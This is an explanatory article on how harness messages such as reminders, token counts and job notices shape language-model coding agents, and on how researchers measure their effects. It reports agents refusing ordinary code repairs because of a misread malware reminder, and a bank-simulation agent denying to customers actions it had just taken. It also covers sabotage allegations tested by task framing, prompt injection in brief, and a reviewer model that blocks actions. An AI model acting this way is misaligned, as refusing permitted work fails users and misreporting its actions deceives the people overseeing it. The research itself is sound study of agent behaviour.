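# How harmless harness messages change the behavior of language model agents

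## What are harness messages, and how do they reach the model?

A language model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as reading a file, running a command or searching the web, and receives the result of each action before it chooses the next. Coding assistants like OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are the most familiar kind. The model itself only turns text into more text. Ordinary software, which developers call the harness or scaffold, builds the model's input, runs the commands that the model requests and decides when to call the model again.

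The harness also adds its own text, called harness messages. These messages list the available tools, give the date, repeat a rule, give a count of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) or report that a background job has finished. Users rarely see them and they aren't meant to trick anyone, but they arrive in the same stream of text as the user's request and can change how the agent handles it.

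### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that Codex follows. The harness assembles a prompt from instructions, tool definitions and the user's request, and sends it to the model. If the model replies with a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt to the model. This repeats until the model replies with a message for the user, which ends the turn. One user request can lead to hundreds of these rounds.

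Anthropic's documentation of the loop behind Claude Code gives the example of a request to fix some failing tests. The model runs the tests and gets three failures. It then reads the source file and the test file, edits the source, and runs the tests again. Once they all pass, it writes a closing sentence with no tool call. Anthropic counts four turns, and the user typed a message only before the first.

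Peleg Pelc, Kaminka and Goldberg (2026) explain in *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* that each call to the model is independent of the others, so the harness has to put everything the model needs to know about the task so far into the context, the whole text the model reads before its next output. They sort the contents by origin: fixed templates, the state of the agent's own software, the state of the environment, the model's earlier replies, and whatever the software computes from these. Even a small choice about what to include, such as whether to keep the model's earlier reasoning, measurably changed the performance of a very basic agent.

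In Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, a simulated Claude Code session, the context already holds about 7,850 tokens before the user types a 45-token request. Not all of these are harness messages in the strict sense, since 2,120 come from instruction files that the user or the user's team wrote, and 680 from notes that the model saved in earlier sessions. More text arrives during the session. When the model reads a file in a certain folder, the harness loads a 380-token rule for that folder, and after an edit a formatting script adds 120 tokens that never appear on the user's screen.

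### One session, as a list and as a sequence

The following session is invented and much shorter than a real one. It stops just before the harness calls the model for the third time.

| Kind of text | Text | Role label |
|---|---|---|
| Harness message: tool list | Tools: read_file(path), edit_file(path, change), run(command). | system |
| Operator's instructions | You are a coding agent. Run the tests after every edit. | system |
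| Harness message: date | Today is December 5, 2026. | user |
| User's request | Invoices with a discount show the wrong total. Please fix this. | user |
| Model's tool call | run(all tests, in the background) | assistant |
| Tool output | Started job 7. | tool |
| Model's tool call | read_file(invoice.py) | assistant |
| Tool output | total = price - discount * quantity | tool |
| Harness message: reminder after a file read | Reminder: check files for malware. Do not improve or extend the code. | tool |
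| Harness message: token count | Tokens used: 21,400 of 200,000. | user |
| Harness message: finished background job | Job 7 has finished: 61 tests passed, 2 failed. | user |

The operator is the company or developer who deploys the model. The last column shows the labels that the harness attaches when it sends the list to the provider. Peleg Pelc and colleagues count four in current interfaces: system, user, assistant (the model) and tool. None is for the harness, so harness messages have to use a label meant for someone else. Harnesses differ in which one they use. Codex describes its file permissions under a "developer" label that OpenAI adds to the usual set, and gives the working directory under the user label. In *Reminders*, documentation for its commercial agent platform, Vectara writes that when a reminder is appended to the user's text, "it looks like the user said it" to the model.

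The model does not receive a list, either. A chat template, a fixed pattern that comes with each model, turns the list into one sequence of tokens and inserts role tokens, special tokens that mark where a message begins or ends and who is speaking. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide from the company that hosts many open models, compares two models with the same ancestor, Mistral-7B, that mark their speakers in different ways. With the wrong markers, either would perform drastically worse. For the session above the sequence would run roughly as follows, with the words in italics standing for role tokens:

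> *(system message opens)* Tools: read_file(path), edit_file(path, change), run(command). You are a coding agent. Run the tests after every edit. *(message ends) (user message opens)* Today is December 5, 2026. *(message ends) (user message opens)* Invoices with a discount show the wrong total. Please fix this. *(message ends) (assistant message opens)* run(all tests, in the background) *(message ends) (tool message opens)* Started job 7. *(message ends) (assistant message opens)* read_file(invoice.py) *(message ends) (tool message opens)* total = price - discount * quantity Reminder: check files for malware. Do not improve or extend the code. *(message ends) (user message opens)* Tokens used: 21,400 of 200,000. Job 7 has finished: 61 tests passed, 2 failed. *(message ends) (assistant message opens)*

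The sequence ends with an open assistant message because a chat model, like any other language model, continues a sequence. Hugging Face notes that without the marker that opens this message, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

In this form, the reminder directly follows the contents of invoice.py, with no role token between them. The token count and the job notice come after the same role token as the user's complaint about invoices, so only their wording shows that a program wrote them.

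### Why harnesses add text late in a run

The usual argument for adding messages during a session, rather than putting every rule and fact at the top of the context, is that instructions lose force as the session grows. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), which documents a coding agent called OpenDev, gives the example of an agent told to run the tests after each edit. The agent does so for the first few turns but has stopped some 20 tool calls later, though the instruction is still in the context. OpenDev's developers saw lapses like this consistently in sessions of more than 15 tool calls. Pydantic's *System Reminders*, the manual for a reminder feature in a library for building agents, calls the problem "instruction fade".

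Those practitioners' reports give no counts, but measurements show that the fade is real and very uneven. On *SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark of long conversations, accuracy in following constraints fell by an average of 27% from the first turn to the last when constraints were added or changed at random points, and by no more than 12% in several simpler settings. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) reports that one model followed a rule against bullet points in 73% of its replies at turn 5 of a scripted debugging session and in 33% at turn 16. The same model always included a required incident number. Another model showed almost no decay. Vectara's warning that an instruction from turn 1 is "effectively invisible by turn 40" is too strong as a general rule.

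Timing may matter as much as distance. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) cites a benchmark on which models were much worse at applying a standing rule when it became relevant than at recalling a fact on request. On the same benchmark, they also got worse at applying the rule as the context grew. This suggests supplying the rule when it is needed, as OpenDev's harness tries to do. Before each new call to the model, the harness checks for eight conditions, including a failed tool call with no retry, five or more file reads in a row, and an attempt to finish with items still open on the to-do list. If it finds one, it adds a short reminder at the very end of the context. It limits how often each reminder can appear (twice for the to-do list) because in earlier versions some appeared at every step and the agent got stuck in a loop responding to them.

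There is some evidence that reminders of this kind work. In *OPRD*, Luo, Lai and colleagues (2026) ran a small coding model on 200 tasks with and without them. With reminders, the model made fewer errors in all four categories tracked, including recovery after a failed tool call and checks after an edit. They did not test irrelevant messages in place of the reminders, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the advice from the effect of an interruption. Luo and colleagues also note that reminders use up context, require someone to build the machinery that inserts them, and make the agent's behavior depend on a particular harness.

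When a long session nearly fills the context, the harness replaces the older part with a summary. Developers call this step compaction, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost in it. Claude Code therefore inserts the project's instruction file again with every request.

Other harness messages update facts that have gone out of date. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* lists typical occasions for such a notice: files have changed on disk, the user has switched an approval setting, the available tools have changed, or the token budget has dropped below a threshold. Some notices come on a fixed schedule. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, several Claude models receive their total token budget at the start of a conversation and a line in the form "Token usage: 35000/1000000; 965000 remaining" after every tool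 call.

The harness could correct such facts where they first appear, at the top of the prompt, but does not because of the cost. To process a prompt, a model computes intermediate results for every token, and these depend on all the tokens before it. Providers store these results and reuse them when the next request begins with exactly the same text, which is called prompt caching. Anthropic's cache covers the tool list first, then the system instructions, then the messages, and requires a byte-for-byte match. Changing one character in the tool list therefore invalidates the stored results for the entire conversation.

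Suppose a session opens with 10,000 tokens and grows by 1,000 before each further call, for 40 calls in all. With caching, the provider processes each token once, for a total of 49,000. Without it, the provider reprocesses the whole context on every call, for a total of 1.18 million. If the harness updated the date at the top of the context before the thirtieth call, the provider would have to reprocess 39,000 tokens because one line changed. In *Don't Break the Cache*, Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026) measured the savings from caching in more than 500 research sessions on four models. Caching cut costs by 41 to 80% compared with a baseline that had a unique identifier at the very top of the prompt, which defeats the cache just as a timestamp would.

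Harnesses therefore append new messages and leave old ones unchanged. Bolin reports that when the working directory changes during a Codex session, the harness adds a new environment message at the end and keeps the old one. The context then holds two working directories, and the model has to infer from their order which one is current. Partly to limit this clutter, Pydantic advises putting rules that always hold in the opening instructions, keeping obligations the model must meet several steps later in the history, and including values that change, such as a count or a time, only in the request they belong to. Anthropic's interface for mid-conversation system messages offers a similar choice.

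### Harmless text that changes decisions

The harness messages described so far are non-adversarial, meaning that they were written without intent to attack, deceive or test the model. In prompt injection, by contrast, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, file or other material the agent will read, hoping the model will follow them as if they came from the user or operator. The difference is the author's purpose, which cannot be read directly from the tokens. A harness's reminder and an attacker's command can appear in the same place at the end of the same file. This is why Anthropic tells developers to keep outside text out of system messages, where it would gain the operator's authority. It is also why results on attacks apply only partly to harness messages. A defense that teaches models to ignore planted commands may not help when a token count leads an agent to stop work early,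 because a token count contains no command.

Harmless messages can change behavior for different reasons, and the invented session has an example of each. The token count gives the agent no relevant information, because almost nine tenths of the budget remain and the number has nothing to do with the discount bug. If the agent skips a test or wraps up early after reading it, that is a side effect by any standard.

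The notice about job 7 is true and useful. Two tests have failed, and a competent agent will look at them before it changes the code. But an agent would be overreacting if it dropped the user's request and worked on two unrelated failures instead.

The malware reminder is an instruction that reaches further than its author meant. The author presumably wanted the agent to leave malicious code alone. Taken literally, though, its second sentence forbids work on any code whatever, invoice.py included, and an agent that obeys it will refuse an ordinary repair. (The wording is invented, but coding agents have carried malware reminders much like it.)

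Which of these cases a message belongs to can change. The same token count would be highly relevant with only 3,000 tokens left, and an agent that ignored it might run out of room in the middle of an edit. If an experiment shows only that notices changed behavior, without considering the task, we can't tell which of these effects it measured.

Some harness messages are meant to change the agent's decision, so a change is not in itself a fault. For example, when an agent is about to announce that it has finished while a to-do item is still open, OpenDev's harness inserts a reminder that names the item, and the agent goes back and completes it. A count of changed decisions therefore means little unless the decisions are compared with what a competent agent would have done with the same information and, where the message is an instruction, with what its author wanted.

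## How do researchers measure the effect of a harmless message?

To tell whether a token count or a reminder changed an agent's work, one has to know what the agent would have done without it, and no single session can show both. Researchers therefore run the same model on the same tasks under two conditions, with the message and without it, and leave everything else alone: the tools, the rest of the prompt, the time limit and the program that checks the answers. Then they compare how often the agent succeeded. If it solved 60% of the tasks with the message and 55% without, the risk difference is 5 percentage points. (The term comes from medicine, where the outcome is usually something bad.)

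Models choose each token partly at random, so careful researchers also use the same random seeds (the numbers that start off the random choices) in both conditions. This has limited benefit because once the message changes one early word of the reply, everything after it can differ. On some systems, even the same prompt and seed give varying results. Researchers therefore need many runs to average out the randomness.

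Other outcomes besides success are worth recording, because a message may make the agent work longer or refuse more often without changing its success rate. A study of context anxiety, an agent's supposed habit of stopping early when it believes its context is nearly full, would have to record when the agent stopped as well as whether it was right.

Researchers often run each task just once per condition, which makes it hard to separate a message's effect from ordinary variation between runs. *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost* (Dickson, 2026) describes an experiment at Shandong University that ran five models through three coding harnesses. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harnesses changed the result for a median of 13% of tasks, or about six, and rerunning the same harness with nothing changed altered just as many. Someone who added a reminder, ran the 45 tasks once more and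 saw six results change could not tell whether the reminder had caused any of the changes.

### A placebo for prompts

Comparing many runs with and without a budget notice does not show whether the information in the notice changed the agent's behavior or whether any additional sentence would have. Models can be sensitive to small changes in the format of a prompt, so an additional sentence might have an effect whatever its content. Drug trials have a similar difficulty, since some patients feel better because they took a pill, so the comparison group gets a pill with no active ingredient. The equivalent for prompts is a placebo message, which has no relevant content but is about as long as the real message and sits in the same place.

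Companies often cap the number of tokens an agent may use, and the harness ends the run when the agent reaches the cap. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Alam and colleagues, 2026) tests whether it helps to tell the agent about the cap. Nabi and colleagues expected it to help, or at least do no harm, because people who have a specific target and can follow their progress usually do better than people with a vague one.

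The researchers' simple harness sent the model a short faulty Python program, ran the model's complete corrected program against hidden tests, and told the model only how many tests had passed. The model could then try again, up to ten times. Most of the evidence comes from 136 tasks in HumanEvalFix, a collection of small functions to which people added bugs. Another 18 tasks came from QuixBugs, a similar collection. The researchers used two open models from the Qwen family, with 30 billion and 4 billion parameters, and carried out 5,835 runs in all, including those used to set the caps.

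The main experiment capped each run at 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts. The harness counted everything the model read and wrote, and ended the run if the next call might exceed the cap. The larger model attempted each of the 136 tasks with four seeds in each of five conditions, so each condition had 544 runs.

| Condition | Sentence added to the system prompt | Cap enforced | Runs solved | Tokens per solved task |
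|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | none | no | 73.5% | 13,720 |
| Budget stated only | budget | no | 76.5% | 12,136 |
| Silent cap | none | yes | 53.5% | 1,179 |
| Cap with placebo | irrelevant | yes | 60.7% | 992 |
| Announced cap | budget | yes | 57.9% | 1,053 |

The budget sentence began "This task has a total budget of", gave the number of tokens, and stated that both input and output counted. The placebo described the task as "one item in a batch of automated program-repair evaluations" on the same system.

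The cap itself had by far the largest effect. It lowered the success rate by 20 percentage points and cut the tokens used per solved task by more than 90%. Comparing the three capped conditions shows the effect of the notice. The model solved the task in 291 of 544 runs with the silent cap, 315 with the budget notice, and 330 with the irrelevant sentence.

If Nabi and colleagues had left out the placebo, they would have found 24 more solved runs with the notice than without it, a gain of 4.4 points, and 11% fewer tokens per solved task. A statistical test would have given a p-value of 0.014, below the usual threshold of 0.05. These results would have fitted their hypothesis, and they could easily have concluded that agents use a budget better when they know about it.

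But the irrelevant sentence, which served as the placebo, gained 39 runs, or 7.2 points, over having no sentence. The budget notice lost 15 runs, or 2.8 points, compared with the placebo. The notice's apparent gain of 4.4 points therefore combines a 7.2-point gain from adding a sentence with a 2.8-point loss from making that sentence about the budget.

In the published counts for each of the three capped conditions, the solved runs and the runs that hit the cap add up to 544, so every failed run ran out of tokens. The placebo must therefore have helped the model reach a correct program sooner, though it's not clear how. Nabi and colleagues suggest that any added sentence shifts the model's output a little, whatever it is about. That would explain why the results changed, but it's less clear why they improved.

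### How certain is a difference of a few points?

Nabi and colleagues give a 95% interval for each difference, computed with a clustered bootstrap. For the budget notice against the placebo, the interval runs from −6.2 to +0.7 points. A program draws 136 tasks at random from the list of 136, putting each one back after drawing it, so some tasks come up several times and others not at all. Each time it draws a task, it includes all of that task's runs in both conditions. It then calculates the difference for the new list. The program repeats this procedure 5,000 times, and the interval covers the middle 95% of the results.

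The method treats each task as a cluster because four runs on the same bug are not independent. The model fixes an easy bug nearly every time and a hard one almost never. Treating the runs as independent would give an interval of about 4 points either way around the 57.9% success rate for the announced cap. The published variances imply about 7 points with clustering by task.

Accounting for which task each run came from widens the interval around the agent's performance but narrows the interval around the difference between two conditions. Both conditions contain the same bugs, so differences in difficulty largely cancel out in the subtraction. The interval for the difference is about 3.5 points either way, while an analysis that treated all the runs as separate and unmatched would give almost 6.

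The same variances show that a single run per task would not have been enough to distinguish a difference of 4.4 or 2.8 points from ordinary variation between runs. In the placebo condition, two runs on the same task gave different results about 13% of the time, which matches the figure from Shandong. If the researchers had run all 136 tasks twice under the same conditions, the two success rates would often have been 3 points apart, and more than 6 points apart about one time in 20.

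The conclusion also depends on how a study defines "no effect". Before the main runs, Nabi and colleagues chose 10 points as the smallest difference they cared about. The whole interval lies within 10 points of zero, so the notice and the placebo are equivalent by that standard. A loss of 5 points is still quite possible, though, and could matter to a company that runs thousands of agents.

They also decided in advance that the only decisive comparison would be between the notice and the placebo, at this cap and on these tasks. This matters because a study with many comparisons will usually find some "significant" differences by chance. Among the other comparisons, the effects of the cap and of the placebo sentence remain significant after a standard correction for this, but the 4.4-point gain (p = 0.014) narrowly fails to.

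### Other caps, a countdown and other wordings

Leaving out the placebo can hide a small harm as well as create a false benefit. In one smaller part of the experiment, on the QuixBugs tasks, the budget notice seemed to raise the solve rate by 7.4 points when the cap allowed only one attempt. Nabi and colleagues followed this up with 408 runs per condition on the larger set of tasks, and the advantage disappeared. The model solved the task in 57.4% of runs with a silent cap, 57.4% with the notice and 61.5% with the placebo. The notice made no difference compared with the silent cap, but it lowered the solve rate by 4.2 points compared with the placebo, with an interval from −8.1 to −0.2.

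Another part more closely resembles the status notices that a real coding agent receives while it works. On every turn, the harness inserted a line with the number of tokens remaining. In the comparison condition, it inserted a neutral line of the form "Automated evaluation system message: attempt log entry recorded." The model solved the task in 58.0% of runs with the countdown and 58.7% with the neutral line, a difference of one run out of 138 per condition.

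This doesn't prove that countdowns have no effect. Since the cap allowed about two attempts, most runs probably contained only one or two of these lines. The sample was also small, and results from samples of this size can vary a good deal. On a subset of 46 tasks, agents scored 7.1 points lower with the budget notice than with the placebo when the programs had their original names, but 3.2 points higher after the researchers renamed the functions.

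Nabi and colleagues also tried three other wordings of the notice. One had an instruction to plan the work and stay within the budget, one had a warning that the attempt would end if the model went over, and one had a lower figure that left room for the final reply. Success rates ranged from 54.3% to 58.7%, so none of the wordings looks like a large improvement.

The experiment's main weakness is that it used only one placebo wording, which mentions evaluation. The neutral line in the countdown test also mentions it. If a model works differently when told that this is an evaluation, the sentence was not a true placebo. A blander sentence might have produced a gain of less than 7.2 points, and some of the 4.4-point gain with the budget notice might be due to the notice's content. Nabi and colleagues acknowledge this and propose testing a set of neutral sentences that differ in length, tone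 and subject.

The result also rests on one model, although the study used two. The smaller model solved 11% of its runs without a cap and none of its 108 runs with one, so its results can't show whether a notice helps. Adding the budget sentence without enforcing the cap gained 2.9 points, but the study had no placebo for comparison, so by its own reasoning that gain can't be credited to the budget.

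Finally, the agents only repaired single functions, in a harness that didn't let them search files or run commands. An agent with room for two attempts has hardly any decisions to make about its budget, while one that makes a hundred tool calls in a large codebase can choose to read fewer files, skip a test or stop early. The researchers had planned to test a leading commercial model on issues from real software projects but had no money for it, so we don't know whether the result would hold there. For now, the experiment is better evidence that studies of prompts need placebos than evidence of how agents in general respond to budgets.

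### Comparisons of whole harnesses

More often, researchers change the entire harness and keep the model the same. Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, did this in a study of the rules a bank must follow with customers. Four open models each handled 156 cases in a simulated bank, such as requests to cancel a loan or refund a fee, under each of five harnesses, for a total of 3,120 episodes.

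One harness looked up all the relevant facts in advance and prompted the model for a decision. Another let the model call tools one at a time, with the bank's full manual in the prompt. The other three were variations on this tool loop. In one, the model had to search for the relevant parts of the manual. In another, the harness added a long customer history. In the last, a second copy of the same model reviewed each message and each action that would change something, and could block any of them.

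A program scored each episode from the log of what the agent had done and the messages it had sent. It counted violations, where the agent did something forbidden, separately from over-refusals, where it failed to do something it should have done. An episode with neither counted as correct. Using the log was sensible because the agent's messages did not always match its actions. In an exploratory analysis, Huyut compared the two and found that in 26% of the violations, the agent had denied to the customer what it had just done.

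Averaged over the four models, the harness made little difference. The share of correct episodes ranged from 87.3% with the searchable manual to 92.1% with the reviewer. But for qwen3.8-flash-next, the share ranged from 82.1% to 93.6%, and this 11.5-point spread moved it from last place among the four models to first. For deepseek-v4.1-flash, the spread was 1.9 points, and Huyut detected no effect.

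The effect of a harness may well depend on the model, but the formal test of this gave a p-value of 0.07, and Huyut calls the evidence suggestive. Extra caution is warranted because the comparisons within each model treat the 156 cases as separate, although they are variations on only 39 situations. Also, the gap between the best and worst of five results can never be negative, so chance alone will produce some spread even if all five harnesses are equally good.

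A larger problem for studying harness messages is that each of these changes alters several things at once. When Huyut replaced the manual with a search tool, the tool list changed, the prompt became much shorter and some of the rules were no longer in view. Part of the damage can be traced to failed searches, since the agent broke the rules in 17.1% of episodes when its search had found no relevant section, against 10.3% when it had found one. With the reviewer, violations fell from 9.6% to 6.4%. The reviewer prevents some violations by blocking the action, but the harness also sends the reviewer's reason back to the agent as text, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the veto from the effect of the message.

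One of Huyut's comparisons comes close to testing a single message. It added a customer history of 80 harmless entries (2,362 words) and changed nothing else about the tool loop. The violation rate rose from 9.6% to 11.1%. Of the 624 pairs of episodes, 11 had a violation only with the history and 2 had one only without it (p = 0.02). The comparison had no placebo, such as a text of the same length about something else, so either the history's content or its length could be responsible.

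*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports larger differences. The study was pre-registered, meaning that Starace made the hypotheses and methods public before collecting the data. GAIA tests general assistants with questions that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Starace ran five models on 139 of these questions, three times each, with three scaffolds: a plain loop of reasoning and tool calls, a design with separate planner, actor and rater roles, and one that writes a full plan before it starts work.

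On the harder questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 28 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 6 points for GPT-5.5. The 28-point gap excludes runs that failed because of a software defect, which mostly affected the two more structured scaffolds. If those runs count as wrong answers, the gap is 14 points. The tools also differed, contrary to the original plan. The plain loop had a web browser, while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. Opus did much better with the structured scaffolds, but this could be due to the planning prompts, the additional roles, the search tool or some combination.

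*Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) cites Starace's result and has the same problem with its own. The paper tests a harness, also called Mingbird, for small models that run on a home computer. In 288 runs it scored 0.886 on a scale from 0 to 1, and three other harnesses scored between 0.405 and 0.631. Wang and Huang acknowledge that this comparison cannot show which part of the software was responsible, so they also switched parts off. When the model announces that it has finished, the harness runs several checks, such as whether the file it was asked to write exists. Without five of the six interventions of this kind, the score on 18 new tasks fell by 0.152, with an interval from 0.064 to 0.246. The gap remained when they added the corresponding instruction to the task text for every version of the harness. So, at least for these small models, the checks had an effect that the written instruction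 did not reproduce.

A comparison of whole harnesses can also hide the effects of individual messages. In the Shandong experiment, the most elaborate harness and the most minimal one had success rates within 5 points of each other on nearly 500 tasks, though the cost per task varied up to threefold across harnesses. METR (2026), an organization that tests the abilities of AI models, likewise reports that in its earlier tests Claude Code and Codex were probably no better than its own scaffolds. The messages inside those harnesses could still affect behavior, because a reminder that prevents some mistakes and a status notice that causes others could cancel out.

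### A quality gap that shrank

In late November 2026, several widely read posts on X accused Anthropic's Claude models of sabotaging machine learning research. *Does Task Framing Change How Claude Code Works?* (2026), which appeared on Xinya Du's website, tested a simpler question by keeping the model and tasks the same and varying only what the prompt told the agent about how its code would be used. These statements were part of the task description, not harness messages, but the same design can measure the effect of a harness message.

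In the main task, Claude Opus 5.5 had to write fast code for graphics processors. The prompt initially had three versions. The first contained only the task, the second added that the code would become training data for a new model, and the third also added that no human would review the code. A session counted as a success only if the code compiled, gave correct results and ran faster than the standard version.

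The first experiment covered eight problems. The success rate fell from 0.92 with the plain task to 0.69 with the full framing, a drop of 23 points, or 25% of the original rate. With only eight problems, two or three difficult ones can produce a large gap by themselves. A rerun on 36 new problems found a gap of 7%, and KIberblick's *Claude-Sabotage* (2026) reports an interval from 25% worse to 11% better. The milder framing also did worse than the stronger one in the rerun, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each added sentence does further damage.

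The time limit also affected the results. Sessions in the first experiment had 20 minutes, and the share that reached the limit rose from 5% with the plain task to 39% with the full framing. These sessions could fail just because they ran out of time. Of the seven interrupted sessions that had saved some code, five had code that passed. *Don't ask your coding agent if it worked* (Zafar, 2026) describes a later version of the study with 855 sessions and a 60-minute limit. About nine in ten sessions then succeeded under every framing, but the agent still took 25% longer and 22% more turns when the prompt said that nobody would review the code.

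The effect on effort persisted, but most of the effect on quality disappeared. The most likely explanation is that the added sentences made the agent work longer and some of the longer runs failed because of the short limit. A token cap can cause the same problem, so anyone who tests a harness message under a cap should record the length of the runs along with the success rate. It is unclear why the agent worked longer. It may have checked its code more thoroughly, which would suggest that it was not sabotaging the code.

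In another of the study's tasks, Claude Code had to find a bug planted in a training script, and it fixed the bug in all 162 sessions. Because every session succeeded, the success rate could not show a small loss of quality. KIberblick also points out that comments in the first experiment's checking script mentioned the study's purpose. The comments were the same under every framing, but they could have affected the agent differently depending on what the prompt had told it.

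The study had no placebo sentence, but its later version added a fourth framing, in which the code would become training data and a senior engineer would review and approve every line. Sessions with this framing were slightly shorter than plain ones, a difference small enough to be chance. Since this prompt also contained extra text and mentioned training data, neither feature alone can easily explain the longer sessions. The remaining explanation is the statement that nobody would look at the code, perhaps in combination with the rest. Testing only that statement, on a task unrelated to AI, would help settle the question.

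## What happens when the harness repeats an instruction?

A reminder is meant to bring an agent back to a rule it has begun to neglect, but a harness that sends reminders automatically will also send them in situations their author never considered. This happened in 2026 with a reminder about malware, and users and researchers found similar problems with instructions to be brief, to keep working and not to ask questions.

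### The malware reminder in Claude Code

In *Regression*, a late April 2026 discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News, a developer complained about Claude Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic supplies both the harness and the model. The developer complained that the harness appended a message about malware whenever the agent read a file. The agent used tokens to check the file, concluded that it was harmless, and then quit anyway because it took the message to forbid writing any code. Anthropic charged for each of these sessions.

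A commenter on Hacker News quoted the message, which has four sentences. A literal reader would take them as follows.

| Wording | Literal meaning |
|---|---|
| On reading any file, "you should consider whether it would be considered malware." | The agent must assess every file it opens. None of the later sentences depends on the answer. |
| "You CAN and SHOULD provide analysis of malware, what it is doing." | The agent may explain malicious code. |
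| "But you MUST refuse to improve or augment the code." | The agent must not fix a bug (which improves code) or add a feature (which augments it). There is no "if it is malware". |
| "You can still analyze existing code, write reports," or answer questions. | These activities remain open to the agent. Editing is not among them. |

The author almost certainly meant "the code" to mean malware, since the sentence starts with "But" and follows one about analyzing malware. However, the agent has just read a file, so "the code" can equally mean whatever is in that file. The last sentence supports this broader reading because it mentions "existing code" in general. If the agent reads it this way, the instruction applies whatever the malware check finds, which is how an agent can declare a file harmless and still refuse to repair it.

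The commenter blamed the prompt for not containing the word "if". Another said Claude refused because it misread the prompt, but added that Anthropic should not give the model an instruction that is easy to misread every time it opens a file.

Many of the complaints concerned subagents, which are agents that the main agent starts to do part of a job. *When Your Coding Agent Refuses to Edit Your Own Code* (Pico, 2026) describes issue 49363 on Claude Code's public issue tracker. A user used five subagents running Claude Opus 4.7 to restructure parts of an open-source program. Three of them refused to write code, and one of those three wrote a detailed plan instead. This is one user's report, and even if the five were a random sample, the true refusal rate could be anywhere from about 23% to 88%.

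It makes sense that subagents would be more exposed. The main agent has seen the user's own words and perhaps an hour of ordinary edits, which suggest that nobody is writing malware. A subagent starts with a short assignment from another model and then reads files that each end with the reminder, so the reminder makes up much more of its context. Some cases may have a simpler explanation. The release notes in *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.117* list a fix for subagents that wrongly got the malware warning when they ran on a different model from the main agent. In those sessions, the main agent may have kept working only because it never saw the reminder.

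Anthropic had already closed an earlier issue about the same problem, with a comment that version 2.1.92 fixed it. The user with the three refusals was running a later version, 2.1.111, which Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) dates to April 16. The fix in version 2.1.117 covers only subagents on a different model, and the notes list no change to the wording. Issue 49363 was still open on April 29.

Pico argues that no wording will work reliably and that agents need cryptographic credentials to show who started them and for what purpose. Pico's company sells such credentials. They might help a harness decide when to leave a warning out, but adding a condition to the third sentence would have been much easier to try first.

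### A limit on words between tool calls

An instruction can also do damage without causing refusals. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a postmortem on a month of complaints about Claude Code, identifies a line in the system prompt as one of three causes. The line applied to every step the agent took, though it was not strictly a reminder because it stood at the top of the context.

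Opus 4.7 writes more than its predecessor, which makes it better at hard problems but uses more tokens. To shorten its output, Anthropic told it to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words "unless the task requires more detail". Grammatically, the exception covers only the final response. The limit on text between tool calls had no exception, even though an agent may need to explain a surprising result or a change of plan there. This could be why the instruction did harm, but Anthropic did not test the two limits separately.

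Anthropic tested the line for several weeks, saw no loss on its chosen evaluations, and released it on April 16. After the complaints, its engineers removed lines from the system prompt to see what each one did, and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic took the line out on April 20. (InfoQ (2026) mentions a Reddit user who still found it in the prompt after the announcement.)

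A 3% drop on one evaluation out of many is weak evidence by itself, particularly without the number of runs or a confidence interval. Anthropic also attributes the harm to the line combined with other prompt changes. Still, the episode shows how a harmful instruction can pass testing, because the evaluations did not include the kind of work it affected. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every system prompt change, and to release changes gradually if they might make the model less capable.

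The line may have had more effect because it gave precise numbers. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) compares an agent's behavior with its instructions in two studies where the agent asked people reflective questions. The agent averaged 3.8 sentences per turn when told to "avoid long responses" and 2.3 when given a limit of two sentences. It was much worse at following rules about manner. When told firmly not to validate everything people said, it still validated them in 52% of its turns, down from 84% with a milder instruction. The two studies had different participants, so the wording may not explain all of the change. But if models follow countable rules more closely than vague ones, mistakes in countable rules will do more harm.

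### Do reminders stop instructions from fading?

*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) measured how compliance with an instruction fades in Claude Code. In most of the study's 1,650 sessions, the project's instruction file required the agent to begin every function it wrote or changed with a certain comment. The agent never added the comment without the file. When the file was present, the odds of compliance fell by about 5.6% with each further function. At that rate, an agent that complied 95% of the time at first would comply about 89% of the time fifteen functions later.

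The decline appeared on only two of the three larger tasks, and it was not steady. Much of it came early, and the median first omission was at the fourth function. McMillan had not planned to test for this pattern and noticed it during the analysis, so it needs confirmation. File length (25 or 500 lines) and the rule's position (top or bottom), which developers usually worry about, had no detectable effect.

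A reminder can recover most of this kind of loss, at least in short exchanges. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026), adding a second task reduced compliance with a formatting instruction by an average of 6.0% for Llama-3.3-70B, 8.9% for o4-mini and 10.2% for DeepSeek-V3.1. A more conspicuous reminder nearly eliminated the loss. It helped most, by 13 to 21%, where the instruction was furthest from the end of the response. All of the text was harmless, but the experiment used single prompts, not long agent sessions.

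For longer sessions, Gamage recommends repeating the rules before the turn at which compliance with a given rule falls below half. The abstract states that this restores compliance, but the study didn't test it, because its three conditions differ only in their tool lists. The right turn would also be hard to predict. Gamage estimates it at 10.6 for one model, with an interval from 5.0 to 16.7, and at 7.1 for another. Failures were also more closely related to the number of tokens in the context than to the number of turns, so turns may be the wrong unit for scheduling reminders. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) describes an alternative in which a second model learns when information from earlier in the run should return to the context.

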